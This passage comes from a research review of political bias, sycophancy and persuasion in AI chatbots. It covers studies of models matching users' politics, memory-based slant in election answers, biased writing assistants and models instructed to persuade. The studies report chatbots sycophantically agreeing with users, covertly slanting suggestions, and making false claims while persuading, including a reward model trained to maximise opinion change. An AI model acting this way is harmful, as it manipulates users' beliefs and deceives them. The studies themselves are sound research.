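| User's stated ideology | liberal or conservative | 0.61 to 1.48, depending on the model |

Changing only the loaded terms reversed which side a model supported in 16.9% of matched pairs for the open models and 4.2% for the closed ones, averaged across multiple-choice and free-text answers. In free text alone, which is closer to how people use chatbots, the rates were 9.8% and 1.2%. Among the closed models, OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna switched sides in 20.9% of multiple-choice pairs, while Anthropic's Claude Haiku 5.5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite did so in no more than 0.9%.

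The result for assumptions is less certain than it looks. In the multiple-choice version, a model rated its agreement with separate statements from each side, and the researchers reversed the scores for one side. A model that rated every statement 4 out of 5 would therefore score 4 on one side's statements and 2 on the other's, and would appear to follow the user's politics. Bianchi and colleagues changed which side "yes" stood for and found that question format does sway models. Free-text answers avoid this scoring problem, and in eight of the ten models assumptions had a larger effect there. But some of those answers may have discussed the assumption in the question without adopting the policy behind it.

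The biographies give better evidence that models respond to the user, because the question stayed the same. The researchers invented 2,700 users who varied in ideology, race, gender, age and education. Stated ideology had by far the largest effect in all eight models with enough usable answers, while the other characteristics mattered little. In this test, at least, a model matched a group's beliefs mainly when users said what they believed, not when they only shared the demographics of the group's typical voters.

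Answers also matched some groups' beliefs more closely than others'. One side's wording and assumptions moved answers 0.74 points from the baseline, while the opposing side's moved them only 0.23. Liberal biographies also pulled answers towards the first side. The researchers suspect that a model's starting position affects how far it will follow a user, but their design can't confirm this.

Each POLI-SHIFT answer came from a single exchange. For *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants*, Timoneda (2026) staged 7,500 longer conversations with six systems. In most of them, a scripted user revealed an opinion over seven messages, then asked a question such as "So should abortion be legal?" and pressed twice for a direct answer. Only the user's opinions differed between versions of the script.

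The six systems handled users' questions about abortion very differently. GPT-5.5 took a position in 93% of its answers, and that position differed by about 3 points on a ten-point scale between strongly conservative and strongly liberal users. Google's Gemma refused to take a side with anyone. Claude Opus 4.8 answered strongly conservative users 35% of the time and almost never answered anyone else. When Grok 4.3 answered, it accommodated conservatives but not liberals. An older version of Grok had accommodated both, so an update can change which group a system agrees with.

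All six systems agreed with the user about pineapple on pizza, which suggests that those that held back on abortion could have agreed there too, but their training or rules stopped them. Five of the six gave every user the same answer on climate change and on the morality of Nazism. Systems therefore seem most likely to agree with the user on political questions that have no settled answer, provided they answer at all.

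Both studies queried the commercial models through an API, which lets software send questions to a model directly. An API leaves out much of what a company adds to its consumer app, including the app's system prompt and any memory of the user.

### Memory of earlier chats

ChatGPT's memory uses information from past conversations to tailor later answers, even if the user never asked it to remember anything. A political remark a user makes while drafting an email could therefore affect an answer about an election weeks later.

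Karadal and Keküllüoğlu (2025), in *Prioritize Economy or Climate Action?*, used new ChatGPT accounts to test whether remembered political views affect later answers. Repeating a statement such as "I believe abortion should be legal" up to ten times did not make ChatGPT save anything to memory, but it did store a summary of the invented user's views when the researchers discussed the subject and gave reasons. They then asked eight questions on other subjects in fresh chats. An account with Republican views received more answers that mentioned "economy" and "local", while one with Democratic views received more that mentioned "democracy" and "global". Because it used so few accounts and questions, the study shows that political memories can affect answers on other subjects, but not how often they do in ordinary use.

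A much better test took place just before the American midterm elections of November 2026. For the Algorithms+Elections Project's *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026), Princeton researchers recruited 160 ChatGPT users in Texas, Ohio, Michigan, Iowa and Maine, which all had competitive Senate races. Participants reported their party, ideology and voting intention in a survey, then installed a browser extension that sent political questions through their own accounts between 31 October and 3 November. The researchers never gave ChatGPT the survey answers, so any information it had about a participant's politics came from that person's own use.

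The questions covered the Senate candidates' positions, the current administration, local election news and voting advice. In one of them, a voter worried mainly about the cost of living asked which Texas Senate candidate to choose. The extension sent each question four times, twice with memory on and twice with memory off. ChatGPT never gives exactly the same answer twice, so a single pair could differ by chance. Two answers with memory off show how large those chance differences are, and the researchers subtracted them:

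$$\text{memory effect} = D_{\text{on, off}} - D_{\text{off, off}}$$

Here $D$ is the average difference in slant between two answers. Two AI models, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6.1, rated the slant of every answer from −3 (favours the Democratic side) to +3 (favours the Republican side). Each model received the four answers together in random order, without any indication of which ones had used memory.

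The memory effect was 0.12 standard deviations, or roughly 0.1 points on the rating scale. More relevant to matching, turning memory on moved answers toward the participant's own party by an average of 0.10 standard deviations, or less than a tenth of a point. This shift is far smaller than those in experiments that state the user's politics outright. Most people's chat histories probably contain weaker political signals than an invented biography does.

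The AI judges found that ChatGPT outright endorsed a voting choice in only 2 of 576 voting-advice answers, both with memory on. The slant seemed to come from what the answers emphasised, since the researchers found only minor differences in sources and tone. Tameez (2026), in a note of the same title for Nieman Lab, quotes their finding that answers with memory cited government websites slightly less often and were 3% shorter. Users would have trouble noticing the slant or these differences even if they compared their answers with a neighbour's.

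The researchers say the 0.12 result shows that personalised answers "contain more partisan slant", but it measures only how much memory changed the slant. It would be just as large if memory had made a slanted answer neutral, as happened in one of their examples. A Republican in Ohio who cared most about prescription drug costs got an answer rated −1.5 without memory and 0 with it. For a Democrat in Michigan who cared most about protecting democracy, memory moved the rating from 0 to −3, and the answer recommended the Democratic candidate. If ChatGPT starts out left of centre, agreeing with its users could make its answers more balanced for Republicans and less balanced for Democrats.

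The results are also preliminary. CITP Blog's *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026), a repost nine days later, gives the same figures and repeats the warning that they may change as the researchers refine their methods and data. The participants were willing to install a research extension, and they asked the researchers' questions rather than their own. Turning memory off doesn't remove all personalisation, because a model often still has access to the user's name and approximate location. But this is the best evidence that a widely used chatbot fits its political slant to its users, because the same people asked the same questions in their own accounts and only the memory setting changed.

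### Users who choose different systems

People can also get agreement by choosing a chatbot that already leans toward their views. Some chatbots now advertise their politics. Brookings' *Is the politicization of generative AI inevitable?*, which gave political quizzes to seven chatbots, found that new chatbots on conservative social media sites were dividing the market. When participants in *On the Effectiveness of Fact Checking Information* (2026) could choose between a left-leaning and a right-leaning fact-checking chatbot, 88.8% of liberals chose the left-leaning one and 64.2% of conservatives chose the right-leaning one. Most moderates also chose the left-leaning one.

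Törnberg and colleagues argue that such choices could reinforce themselves. If Republicans prefer one chatbot and Democrats another, and each company trains its model on its own users' feedback, the models' political slants will diverge, giving later users more reason to choose by party. The researchers call this the "centrifugal alignment spiral".

The evidence for the first part of the argument comes from an earlier experiment in which 1,884 Americans compared answers from four AI systems. Republicans were more likely than Democrats to choose Grok, and Democrats were more likely to choose Claude. The gap between the parties' choices was 10.3 percentage points in an initial task. People still chose along party lines in a later task that paid them for accuracy, where the gap was 19.9 points.

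Next, the researchers tested whether feedback from different audiences would make identical models answer differently. They made two copies of each of three open models, then trained one copy on feedback from a simulated audience that was 90% Democratic and the other on feedback from one that was 90% Republican. For each of 500 survey questions, the model wrote eight answers, and each simulated user preferred the one most popular with that user's party in real polls. The researchers then asked both copies 160 new questions on which the parties disagree strongly. The two copies of Qwen gave different answers to 40.9% of these questions, compared with 20.6% for GPT-OSS and 12.1% for Mistral. In all five training runs for each model, the Democratic-trained copy's answers were on average more popular with Democrats.

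Some of these differences may be random, because the researchers did not train two copies on the same audience. Their consistent direction is stronger evidence of an effect. In Qwen, the effect also extended to subjects the researchers had left out of training, but it did so less consistently in the other two models. With gentler training, the copies differed on fewer than 4% of questions.

The 90/10 split was deliberately extreme. If two chatbots divided the market evenly, a 19.9-point gap would split each one's audience about 60/40. The simulated users were also more uniform than real ones, because every Democrat in the experiment had the same preferences.

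To see what happens when choice and training repeat, Törnberg and colleagues built a simulation with 5,000 users and four models. Each user $i$ has a political position $x_i$ from −1 (left) to +1 (right), and each model $m$ has a position $z_m$. Users tend to choose nearby models, and a parameter $\alpha$ sets how strongly distance affects their choice. After each round, a model's new position combines its old one with its users' feedback:

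$$z_m^{\text{new}} = (1-\eta-\lambda)\, z_m + \eta\, \bar f_m$$

Here $\bar f_m$ is the average feedback from the model's own users, $\eta$ is how strongly the model responds to it, and $\lambda$ pulls every model back toward the centre.

A smaller version with two models shows when the spiral starts. The models begin at −0.05 and +0.05, half the users are at −0.4 and half at +0.4, and the researchers' standard values of $\eta = 0.05$ and $\lambda = 0.01$ apply. If $\alpha = 4$, about 60% of right-leaning users and 40% of left-leaning users choose the right-hand model, so that model's audience averages about 0.08. This is further right than the model, and the model moves out to about 0.051. If $\alpha = 2$, the split is only 55 to 45 and the audience averages about 0.04. This is nearer the centre than the model, and the model moves back to about 0.049. Small differences between the models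 therefore grow with each round when $\alpha = 4$ and fade when $\alpha = 2$.

The existing data can't distinguish these cases, because no one has measured how far apart the systems in the choice experiment seemed to participants. The 19.9-point gap implies an $\alpha$ of about 4 if the systems seemed about as far apart as the two in this example, and about 2 if they seemed twice as far apart. The main simulation used the higher value and produced the spiral, but the researchers also found plausible settings in which the spiral did not occur. Users in the main simulation also chose only by politics, whereas real customers care about price and quality too.

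Training practices matter as much as users' choices. In the simulation, the models barely diverged when they all learned from everyone's feedback. A test with two copies of a very small Qwen model had a similar result. The copies differed on 31.9% of new questions when they learned from separate feedback, but on only 3.8% when both learned from the general population's feedback. Companies disclose little about how they use feedback, so outsiders can't tell which arrangement is closer to current practice.

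Personalisation could work against the spiral, because people have less reason to leave a chatbot that already agrees with them. Mistral's two copies moved apart the least under one-sided feedback, but Mistral adapted its answers most clearly when the training examples named the user's party. Qwen showed the opposite pattern. So even if supporters of every party used the same chatbot, it could give each party different answers, and auditors who asked questions without a user's history would miss the difference.

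## Whether conversation with a slanted or persuasive AI changes minds

People can read a slanted answer without changing their minds, so researchers test separately whether slanted systems change opinions. In some experiments, an AI system favours one side while helping people with a task, such as writing an essay. These experiments most closely resemble how people already use chatbots and writing tools. In other experiments, researchers instruct a model to persuade, which shows how much influence an operator could gain by trying. Opinions shifted in both kinds of experiment, often by around ten points on a 100-point scale when the model was instructed to persuade. Most of that shift fades within months, and the participants were paid.

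### Chatbots that lean while they help

For *Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making*, Fisher, Feng and colleagues (2024) recruited 299 Americans, half Democrats and half Republicans, and gave them a chatbot to consult. It ran on GPT-3.5, an early ChatGPT model. Hidden instructions made it liberal for some participants and conservative for others, while the rest used a neutral version. The researchers did not tell participants that it might be biased.

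In one task, participants gave their opinions on obscure subjects, asked the chatbot about them and then gave their opinions again. The subjects included covenant marriage, which is harder to end in divorce, and a 1900 American wildlife law. Few people have settled views on these subjects, and about 81% of participants began by asking the chatbot what the subject was.

The researchers report each chatbot's effect as a coefficient $\beta$. Compared with using the neutral version, using the chatbot multiplies the odds of a more conservative shift by $e^{\beta}$. On subjects that liberals usually support, the conservative chatbot's coefficient was 1.44 for Democrats and 1.42 for Republicans, so it roughly quadrupled the odds for both. On subjects that conservatives usually support, the conservative chatbot multiplied Democrats' odds by about 2.7, while the liberal chatbot more than halved the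 odds for both parties.

The conservative chatbot did not noticeably increase Republicans' support for conservative causes, probably because they already supported them strongly. The liberal chatbot increased support for liberal causes no more than the neutral one did, because the neutral one also increased that support in both parties. A chatbot can therefore shift opinion without taking a side, perhaps just by explaining what a policy is for.

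In the other task, participants played a mayor dividing leftover money among four services. They showed their plan to the chatbot, discussed its feedback and then made a final decision. The largest average changes came when the chatbot and the participant were on opposite sides:

| Change in share of the budget, in percentage points | Education | Welfare | Public safety | Veterans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
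| Democrats with the conservative chatbot | −5.7 | −2.7 | +3.0 | +5.5 |
| Republicans with the liberal chatbot | +5.0 | +3.4 | −6.6 | −1.8 |

These figures compare each person's final plan with their first one. Compared with the changes in the neutral group, only two of the four in each row were statistically significant, meaning larger than chance would easily explain. All four were significant when the chatbot shared the participant's politics. Fisher and colleagues write that people moved more with a chatbot on their own side, but the largest average changes they report occurred with a chatbot on the other side. With about 50 people in each combination of party and chatbot, the experiment is too small to settle the question.

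The slanted chatbots used much the same persuasive techniques as the neutral one, but emphasised different things. The conservative version talked about citizens' safety and veterans' sacrifices, and the liberal one about a fairer society. Only 54% of the participants who used a slanted chatbot recognised that it was biased, and those who did were swayed about as much as those who didn't. That comparison is weak, because the researchers asked about bias only afterwards and the groups were small. People who said they knew more than most about AI seemed to be swayed slightly less.

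### Writing assistants

Unlike a chatbot, autocomplete offers text without being asked, while people are trying to express their own thoughts. Many email programs and word processors now include it. *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues, 2023) was the first study to show that a slanted writing assistant could change opinions on a public issue. The researchers asked 1,506 Americans to write a short post on whether social media is good for society. About a third wrote alone. The others had an assistant, based on OpenAI's GPT-3, that suggested how to continue whenever they paused. Half of this group got suggestions arguing that social media is good, and the other half got suggestions arguing that it is bad.

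The slant was hard to maintain. When the model received only one hidden instruction at the start, it switched to the writer's side whenever the writer argued strongly for the opposite view, so the researchers had to insert a reminder before each new sentence from the writer. A real assistant with a mild, accidental slant might therefore adopt its users' opinions, much as a sycophantic chatbot does.

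With the reminders in place, people were about twice as likely as those writing alone to argue the assistant's side in any given sentence. Their opinions also shifted, by 0.22 standard deviations with the favourable assistant and 0.19 with the critical one. In a survey after the task, 45% of those with the favourable assistant said social media was good for society, compared with 35% of those who had written alone.

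Haste only partly explains why participants followed the assistant. Those who wrote their five sentences in under 160 seconds followed it more closely, but those who took four to six minutes also followed it. On average, participants wrote 63% of their sentences without accepting any suggested text.

Few participants noticed the slant. Only 10% of those who already agreed with the assistant said its suggestions were unbalanced, compared with 30% of those who disagreed. More than half of those who disagreed called the suggestions balanced and reasonable. People who agreed with the assistant also accepted more of its suggestions. Jakesch and colleagues had to identify who already agreed by asking participants afterward what they had believed, and the experiment had slightly altered those memories.

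This experiment could not show whether the writing mattered, because reading the same arguments might have changed people's minds just as much. Sterling Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and four colleagues tested that in two experiments with 2,582 people in total, reported in *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users’ Attitudes on Societal Issues* (*Science Advances*, March 2026). Dolan (2026) describes both experiments in *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics*.

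In the first experiment, 1,485 people wrote about standardised tests in schools. Some wrote alone, some used an AI assistant biased in favour of the tests, and some read a list of the assistant's arguments before writing alone. Those who used the assistant ended up more favourable to the tests than those who wrote alone without the list, by nearly half a point on a five-point scale, or about 12 points on a scale of 0 to 100. Reading the list had a weaker effect, so something about writing with the assistant influenced people beyond the arguments themselves.

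The shift also appeared among the roughly 30% of users who accepted none of the suggested words. These users probably disagreed with the assistant more than most to begin with, so their prior opinions are less likely to explain the shift.

For the second experiment, the researchers recorded the opinions of 1,097 people weeks before asking them to write about the death penalty, voting rights for people with criminal convictions, genetically modified organisms or fracking. The opinions of those who wrote with a slanted assistant shifted towards its side, while the control group's did not shift. Most users again called the assistant reasonable and balanced, and a majority firmly denied that it had influenced them.

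*Reactive Writers* (Bhat, Aubin Le Quéré and colleagues, 2026) examined how this influence works. The researchers interviewed 19 people straight after a writing session while replaying a recording of it, and analysed the logs of 1,291 other sessions. Writers often started reading the assistant's suggestions before they had worked out what they thought, and then judged those suggestions instead of coming up with ideas. A topic was much more likely to appear in the final text if the assistant had raised it, even after the researchers accounted for words the writer had accepted directly. The writers still felt fully in control, because they could have changed anything.

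This would explain why rejecting the suggested words gives little protection. A writer who deletes a suggested sentence about cyberbullying has still spent a moment thinking about it instead of something else.

### Learning a system's errors

The writing experiments each lasted a few minutes, but people use AI systems repeatedly. In *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, Glickman and Sharot (2024) tested the effects of repeated use, using tasks with known right answers.

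Fifty people saw groups of 12 faces for half a second each and said whether the faces were on average more sad or more happy. Half the groups were sad, but people answered "more sad" 53% of the time. The researchers trained an image-recognition system on those answers, and it answered "more sad" 65% of the time. The system exaggerated the bias because people's answers were inconsistent, and guessing the more common answer is a good strategy when nothing else predicts well. When the researchers replaced the answers with random ones that were also "more sad" 53% of the time, the system answered "more sad" every time.

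A new group then did the task 300 times, seeing the system's answer after giving their own. At first they answered "more sad" 49.9% of the time, but by the last set of trials this had risen to 61.4%. Because they answered before seeing the system's answer about those faces, they had learned its bias rather than just copying its answers. People who saw other humans' answers instead showed no such increase.

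Part of the difference came from the system's more biased answers and part from people's trust in AI. Participants reached 55.3% when the researchers presented the system's answers as a person's, and 54.6% when they presented human answers as an AI system's.

In another task, people estimated what share of dots were moving to the right, alongside an algorithm that overstated it by about 25 points. Their own estimates rose by about 2 points in the main experiment and 5 in a longer one, at most a fifth of the algorithm's error. They also believed that an accurate algorithm had affected them more than the biased one, though the two had affected them equally.

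Judging the mood of 12 faces doesn't involve political loyalties, so these figures are weak evidence of how fast a slanted chatbot would change a voter's opinions. But Glickman and Sharot found a similar effect on a social judgement. They used the image generator Stable Diffusion, which produced white men 85% of the time when prompted for a financial manager. People who saw such images became more likely to pick a white man from a set of six faces as the probable financial manager, while people who saw abstract patterns did not.

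### Whether warnings help

In their second experiment, Williams-Ceci and her colleagues told some participants about the assistant's bias before they wrote and others straight afterwards. Neither disclosure reduced the shift. "Nothing helped," one of the researchers, Mor Naaman, said in Scientific American's *AI autocomplete doesn’t just change how you write*.

Warnings have worked in other settings. In *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, participants classified tissue samples with an AI system that got some of them wrong, then classified more without it. A warning reduced how much of the system's bias they carried over. In *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, ChatGPT argued against people's economic misconceptions and was less persuasive when they thought it was politically biased.

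The difference may arise because these tasks give people a clear moment to apply the warning. They can recheck a tissue sample or discount a chatbot that is openly arguing with them, but a writing suggestion arrives mid-sentence, when the writer is busy with something else. This is a guess, because the three studies differ in many other ways. If it is right, a general notice about AI bias would probably have the least effect where the influence is hardest to notice.

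### Models told to persuade

Operators who want to change minds can instruct a model to argue for a position rather than rely on a subtle slant. In *The levers of political persuasion with conversational artificial intelligence*, published in *Science*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 76,977 British adults each talk with one of 19 models instructed to argue for a set position on one of 707 political issues. The preprint, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, explains in detail what made some models more persuasive than others.

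Talking with GPT-4o changed people's views 41% more than reading a 200-word message it had written. With the larger GPT-4.5, the difference was 52%. A month later, between 36% and 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained.

A model's size affected its persuasiveness less than many people had feared. Among open models that the researchers had trained to chat in the same way, using ten times as much computing power to build the model added about 1.8 percentage points to its effect. Among commercial models, size did not reliably predict persuasiveness. Two versions of GPT-4o, released about seven months apart and thought to be the same size, differed by 3.5 points because OpenAI had changed the post-training. The researchers estimated that making the best models of early 2025 a hundred times larger would add only 3.2 points. Tailoring the argument to the individual had an even smaller effect.

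The researchers then tried post-training of their own. Developers use reward models to predict which answers raters will like, but the researchers trained one on 56,283 conversations to predict how far a reply would change someone's opinion. At each turn, the chatbot wrote at least 12 possible replies and sent the one with the highest score. This added 2.3 points to the effect of the open models. Training the models to imitate about 9,000 of the most persuasive earlier conversations did not measurably increase the effect.

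The reward model raised the persuasive effect of a small version of Meta's Llama from about 6 points to about 9, roughly level with the older GPT-4o. Anyone with a good computer can run a model of that size, and no company can refuse them access or watch what they do with it. An outsider who wants to influence a large group therefore doesn't need a leading lab's best model, although collecting tens of thousands of conversations for training would take money and time.

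The researchers also compared eight strategies that they told the AI to use, including telling stories, appealing to the person's moral values and asking about their views before arguing. Supplying plenty of facts and evidence worked best, moving people by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for a plain order to be as persuasive as possible. Appealing to moral values and asking first both did worse than the plain order.

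The number of checkable claims a model makes also seems to explain much of the variation between models. The researchers counted these claims in each conversation, whether true or false. Among the eight strategies, each extra claim was associated with another 0.3 points of persuasion. Across all the versions they tested, the number of claims accounted for 44% of the explainable differences in persuasive effect, and for 75% among commercial models.

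Models that made more claims also made more false ones. Overall, 81% of the claims were accurate. But when the newer GPT-4o was told to use facts, its accuracy fell from 78% to 62%, and GPT-4.5's fell from 70% to 56% in one of the experiments. Apparently, a model that has to keep producing supporting facts runs out of true ones. The false claims themselves don't seem to have persuaded people. When the researchers told a large Llama model to invent information, it made more false claims but was no more persuasive.

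In the 500 conversations that the researchers' analysis predicted would be the most persuasive, people's views moved by 15.9 points on average, and by 26.5 points among those who initially disagreed. Nearly 30% of the claims in those conversations were inaccurate. An operator who trains a chatbot only to change minds may therefore deceive people without intending to.

### AI against human experts

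An effect of ten points is hard to interpret without knowing what a skilled person could achieve in the same conversation. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared leading models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, with several kinds of human persuader. The study covered 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people, who did not know whether they were talking to a person or a machine.

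The human persuaders were skilled or experienced. The elite debaters had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. They chose the ten policy issues, did about eight hours of paid research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The canvassers came from a British fundraising firm, and the typical one had held about 10,000 canvassing conversations at work. Another group came from the top tenth of a persuasion tournament with 1,154 entrants.

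| Human persuaders | Their effect, in points | AI's lead, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Best tournament entrants | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

During eight hours of coaching, debaters could practise against the AI that had beaten them, see how much each of their conversations had shifted the other person's view, and read what the AI would have written at any point. They then used 54% more factual claims, but their improvement in persuasiveness was too small to distinguish from chance. None of the 275 people in the first two experiments clearly beat the AI average.

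The AI lost its lead over the coached debaters only when the researchers limited the length and speed of its replies. It normally wrote 294 words per reply, almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words and took about a minute and a half. At a similar length and speed, the estimated difference between them was 0.0 points. People who talked with the limited version rated the strength of its arguments and how much they had learned much lower. Their ratings for enjoyment and feeling understood fell only about half as much.

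The limits cut the AI's factual claims from about 37 per conversation to 12 and reduced its persuasive effect by 4.2 points. At the earlier rate of 0.3 points per claim, removing 25 claims should have reduced the effect by about 7.5 points. Either each extra claim adds less when a conversation already contains many, or the two sets of models and issues differ too much for one rate to fit both.

People were also poor at judging whether the claims were true. The share of false claims in a conversation was almost unrelated to whether people thought their partner had lied or made things up. A slanted system can therefore persuade people with false information about as easily as with true information, and whoever builds or operates it is responsible for correcting that.

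The AI's lead was larger among people who started out less favourable to the position it was arguing. It was 8.7 points for someone a quarter of the way up the range of starting opinions and 3.7 for someone three-quarters of the way up. Part of the gap may exist because people who start out favourable have less room to move, since someone who already rates a policy at 90 can rise by only 10. But the AI also won over more of the people who initially opposed the position. After talking with it, 48% of them supported the position, compared with 24% to 34% for the different groups of human persuaders.

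Campaigns try to change more than opinions on policy. *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, published by Lin and colleagues in *Nature* in 2025, covers voters in three countries. Hackenburg and colleagues cite it as evidence that AI can shift voters' preferences, but they also say that AI may be more or less persuasive on weightier decisions, such as the choice of a candidate, than it was in their own study.

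In their own test of behaviour, the researchers let people give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children after a conversation with Claude Opus 4.6 or with a canvasser. The canvassers' firm had spent seven years raising funds for the charity. The AI raised 21.3 pence more per person than a neutral chat did, and the canvassers raised 6.6 pence more. The researchers had told the AI to explain what a donation achieves rather than to supply as many facts as possible, because earlier work had found that conversations packed with facts are less effective at getting people to act.

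The humans might have done better under other conditions. They could not paste in prepared text or type while waiting for a reply. Canvassers may also be less skilled when typing, and the researchers note that a friend or a doctor may have more influence than a stranger. The study shows that AI is better at persuading strangers by text, a finding that applies to much of modern campaigning but not to face-to-face canvassing.

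In September 2026, five to ten months after the conversations, the researchers asked participants for their opinions again. Among those who replied, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 to 0.4, too small to distinguish from zero. The donation effect had also disappeared. The remaining 1.9 points counter the common objection that participants only tell researchers what they want to hear, since few people would keep up a polite answer for months.

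### Attention that researchers paid for

In all these studies of political opinion, the researchers recruited the participants. Hackenburg and colleagues paid people about £12 an hour for conversations that typically lasted 14 minutes. Fisher's participants had to send the chatbot at least three messages, and Jakesch's had to write at least five sentences on a set subject. In the large British study, people could leave after two exchanges and still be paid, yet they stayed for seven on average, so many of them must have found the conversation interesting. But they had already signed up for a paid survey, and nothing else on the screen competed for their attention.

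A chatbot's effect on a population depends partly on how many people choose to discuss the issue with it. Suppose a chatbot is instructed to argue for a policy, and one user in 50 chooses to discuss it for 15 minutes. If those users moved by 12.9 points and the rest not at all, the average shift across all users would be $12.9/50$, or about 0.26 points. After ten months it would be about 0.04 points. The one-in-50 figure is invented, but applying any laboratory result to a population requires some such fraction. In the eight-week field experiment by Velez and colleagues, stealth persuasion had little effect on political views.

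Repeated conversations could strengthen the effect. People may talk with the same chatbot hundreds of times in a year, while most of these experiments measured one sitting. Participants' bias grew over repeated rounds in Glickman and Sharot's tasks, but they weren't exposed to news or other people's opinions between rounds, as chatbot users are between conversations. Hackenburg and colleagues list the effect of repeated political conversations as an open question.

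Writing assistants need less cooperation from the user, because their suggestions appear whether or not the user wants to discuss politics. But the experiments had participants write about public issues, and most emails aren't about those. They also used a much stronger slant than users are likely to encounter by accident. In Jakesch's experiment, 86% of the full sentences the assistant suggested supported the side the researchers had chosen, whereas ChatGPT's memory changed the slant of its election answers only slightly.

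## When agreement with a group's beliefs makes influence easier

According to the catalogue entry, manipulation is a particular risk when a system's bias matches what a group already believes. The persuasion experiments give this little support. Fisher's slanted chatbots moved people in both parties, and AI's lead over expert persuaders was larger among people who were initially less favourable to the position it argued for. But those experiments measured how far people moved towards a position. A system that agrees with a group might instead make its members surer of what they already think, or win their trust and keep them as users.

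A chatbot's agreement with people doesn't seem to make their beliefs easier to change, although people resist more when they think a chatbot is on the other side. Agreement can harden a belief, mainly when the chatbot supplies facts for only one side. It also wins approval, but people don't seem to want more agreement than ordinary chatbots already offer. Researchers know least about whether an operator could use the resulting trust to change minds on another subject.

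### Why agreement might help

*Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (DiGiuseppe and Robison, 2026) draws on decades of research suggesting that people discount what they hear from a source they think is on the other side. They may also argue back. In what psychologists call motivated reasoning, people who want to protect a belief or a party look for flaws in unwelcome evidence and accept welcome evidence more easily.

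Even someone who cares only about the truth has a reason to trust a source that agrees with them. *Media Bias and Reputation* (Gentzkow and Shapiro, 2005) gives the example of a newspaper reporting that scientists have achieved cold fusion. A reader who thinks this very unlikely will sensibly conclude that the newspaper probably has poor information. By the same logic, a report that matches the reader's expectations makes the newspaper look more accurate.

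An example with numbers shows what this does to influence. Suppose a source is either reliable, and right 90% of the time, or no better than a coin toss, and right 50% of the time. Listeners start out thinking these equally likely. The source then asserts a claim, X. If X is true, the chance that the source asserts it is the average of 0.9 and 0.5, or 0.7. If X is false, the chance is the average of 0.1 and 0.5, or 0.3. A listener who gave X a probability of $p$ should now believe it with probability

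$$P(X \mid \text{asserted}) = \frac{0.7p}{0.7p + 0.3(1-p)}$$

and should think the source reliable with probability

$$P(\text{reliable} \mid \text{asserted}) = \frac{0.5\,[0.9p + 0.1(1-p)]}{0.7p + 0.3(1-p)}$$

The source then makes an unrelated claim that every listener initially gives a 50% chance of being true. A listener who thinks the source is reliable with probability $r$ raises that estimate to $0.9r + 0.5(1-r)$.

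| Belief in X beforehand | Belief in X afterwards | Probability that the source is reliable | Belief in the new claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 90% | 0.60 | 74% |
| 20% | 37% | 0.34 | 64% |

The sceptic's belief in X rises by 17 points and the believer's by only 10, even though the sceptic ends up trusting the source less. The assertion multiplies both listeners' odds by 7/3, but the believer is already close to the top of the scale. On the new question, the believer moves by 24 points and the sceptic by 14. Agreement therefore leaves less room for influence on the original subject but increases trust, which the source can use on other subjects.

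That trust can grow with repeated agreement. If the source agrees with the first listener on five separate beliefs, each held with 80% confidence, the listener becomes 88% confident that the source is reliable. The source's answer to a new question would then raise the listener's confidence in that answer from 50% to 85%, even though the listener has never checked any of the source's answers.

If the two listeners could check whether X is true, they should end up trusting the source equally, whatever they believed at the start. Both should think the source reliable with probability 0.64 if X turned out to be true, and 0.17 if it turned out to be false. Gentzkow and Shapiro therefore expect news companies to slant their reports less on subjects such as the weather and sports results, where readers soon learn the truth, than on foreign wars and tax policy, where readers may wait years for an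 answer or never get one. Many of the political questions people ask chatbots are similarly hard to check.

The inference also depends on the listener not knowing that the source tailors its answers. A chatbot that always agrees with its user would have asserted X to the believer whether or not X was true. A believer who knew this would learn nothing from the answer, so their belief in X would stay at 80% and their estimate of the source's reliability at 0.50. The trust a sycophantic chatbot gains should therefore depend heavily on whether users realise that it tailors its answers.

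People rate sources roughly as this theory predicts. In a survey that Gentzkow and Shapiro cite, nearly 30% of American conservatives said they could believe all or most of what Fox News reported, compared with under 15% of liberals. The pattern was reversed for National Public Radio. But loyalty to one's own side would produce the same figures, and so would confirmation bias (a preference for information that supports one's views). In a 1979 experiment, people judged studies of the death penalty as better done when the results supported their own opinion. Researchers often cite this as evidence of confirmation bias, but Gentzkow and Shapiro point out that rational readers could produce the same result.

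A later model, in *Ideological Bias and Trust in Information Sources* (Gentzkow, Wong and Zhang, 2024), suggests that a small bias in people's own thinking could have a large effect on whom they trust. People in the model never learn the truth directly, so they judge sources by comparing them with their own reasoning, which they wrongly assume is unbiased. Suppose a woman's reasoning about the news has a correlation of only 0.1 with the truth and, because of a slight bias, a correlation of 0.1 with her party's line. A source that is always right and a source that always repeats the party line will match her reasoning equally well, so if she follows just one of them, she can't tell which kind it is.

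Following more sources may not solve this problem. In the model, people with access to a wide range of sources can disagree about as much as people who see only sources from their own side. If that is also true of chatbots, someone who consults several could still end up trusting the one that shares her bias.

### A chatbot on the other side

DiGiuseppe and Robison tested what happens when people hear that a chatbot leans against their party. They recruited 2,144 Americans who held at least one of six beliefs that most academic economists reject, such as that tax cuts pay for themselves or that limits on rent increases improve the supply of affordable housing. Each person had a three-round conversation with ChatGPT (GPT-4.1), which had instructions to argue for the economists' view without making up evidence.

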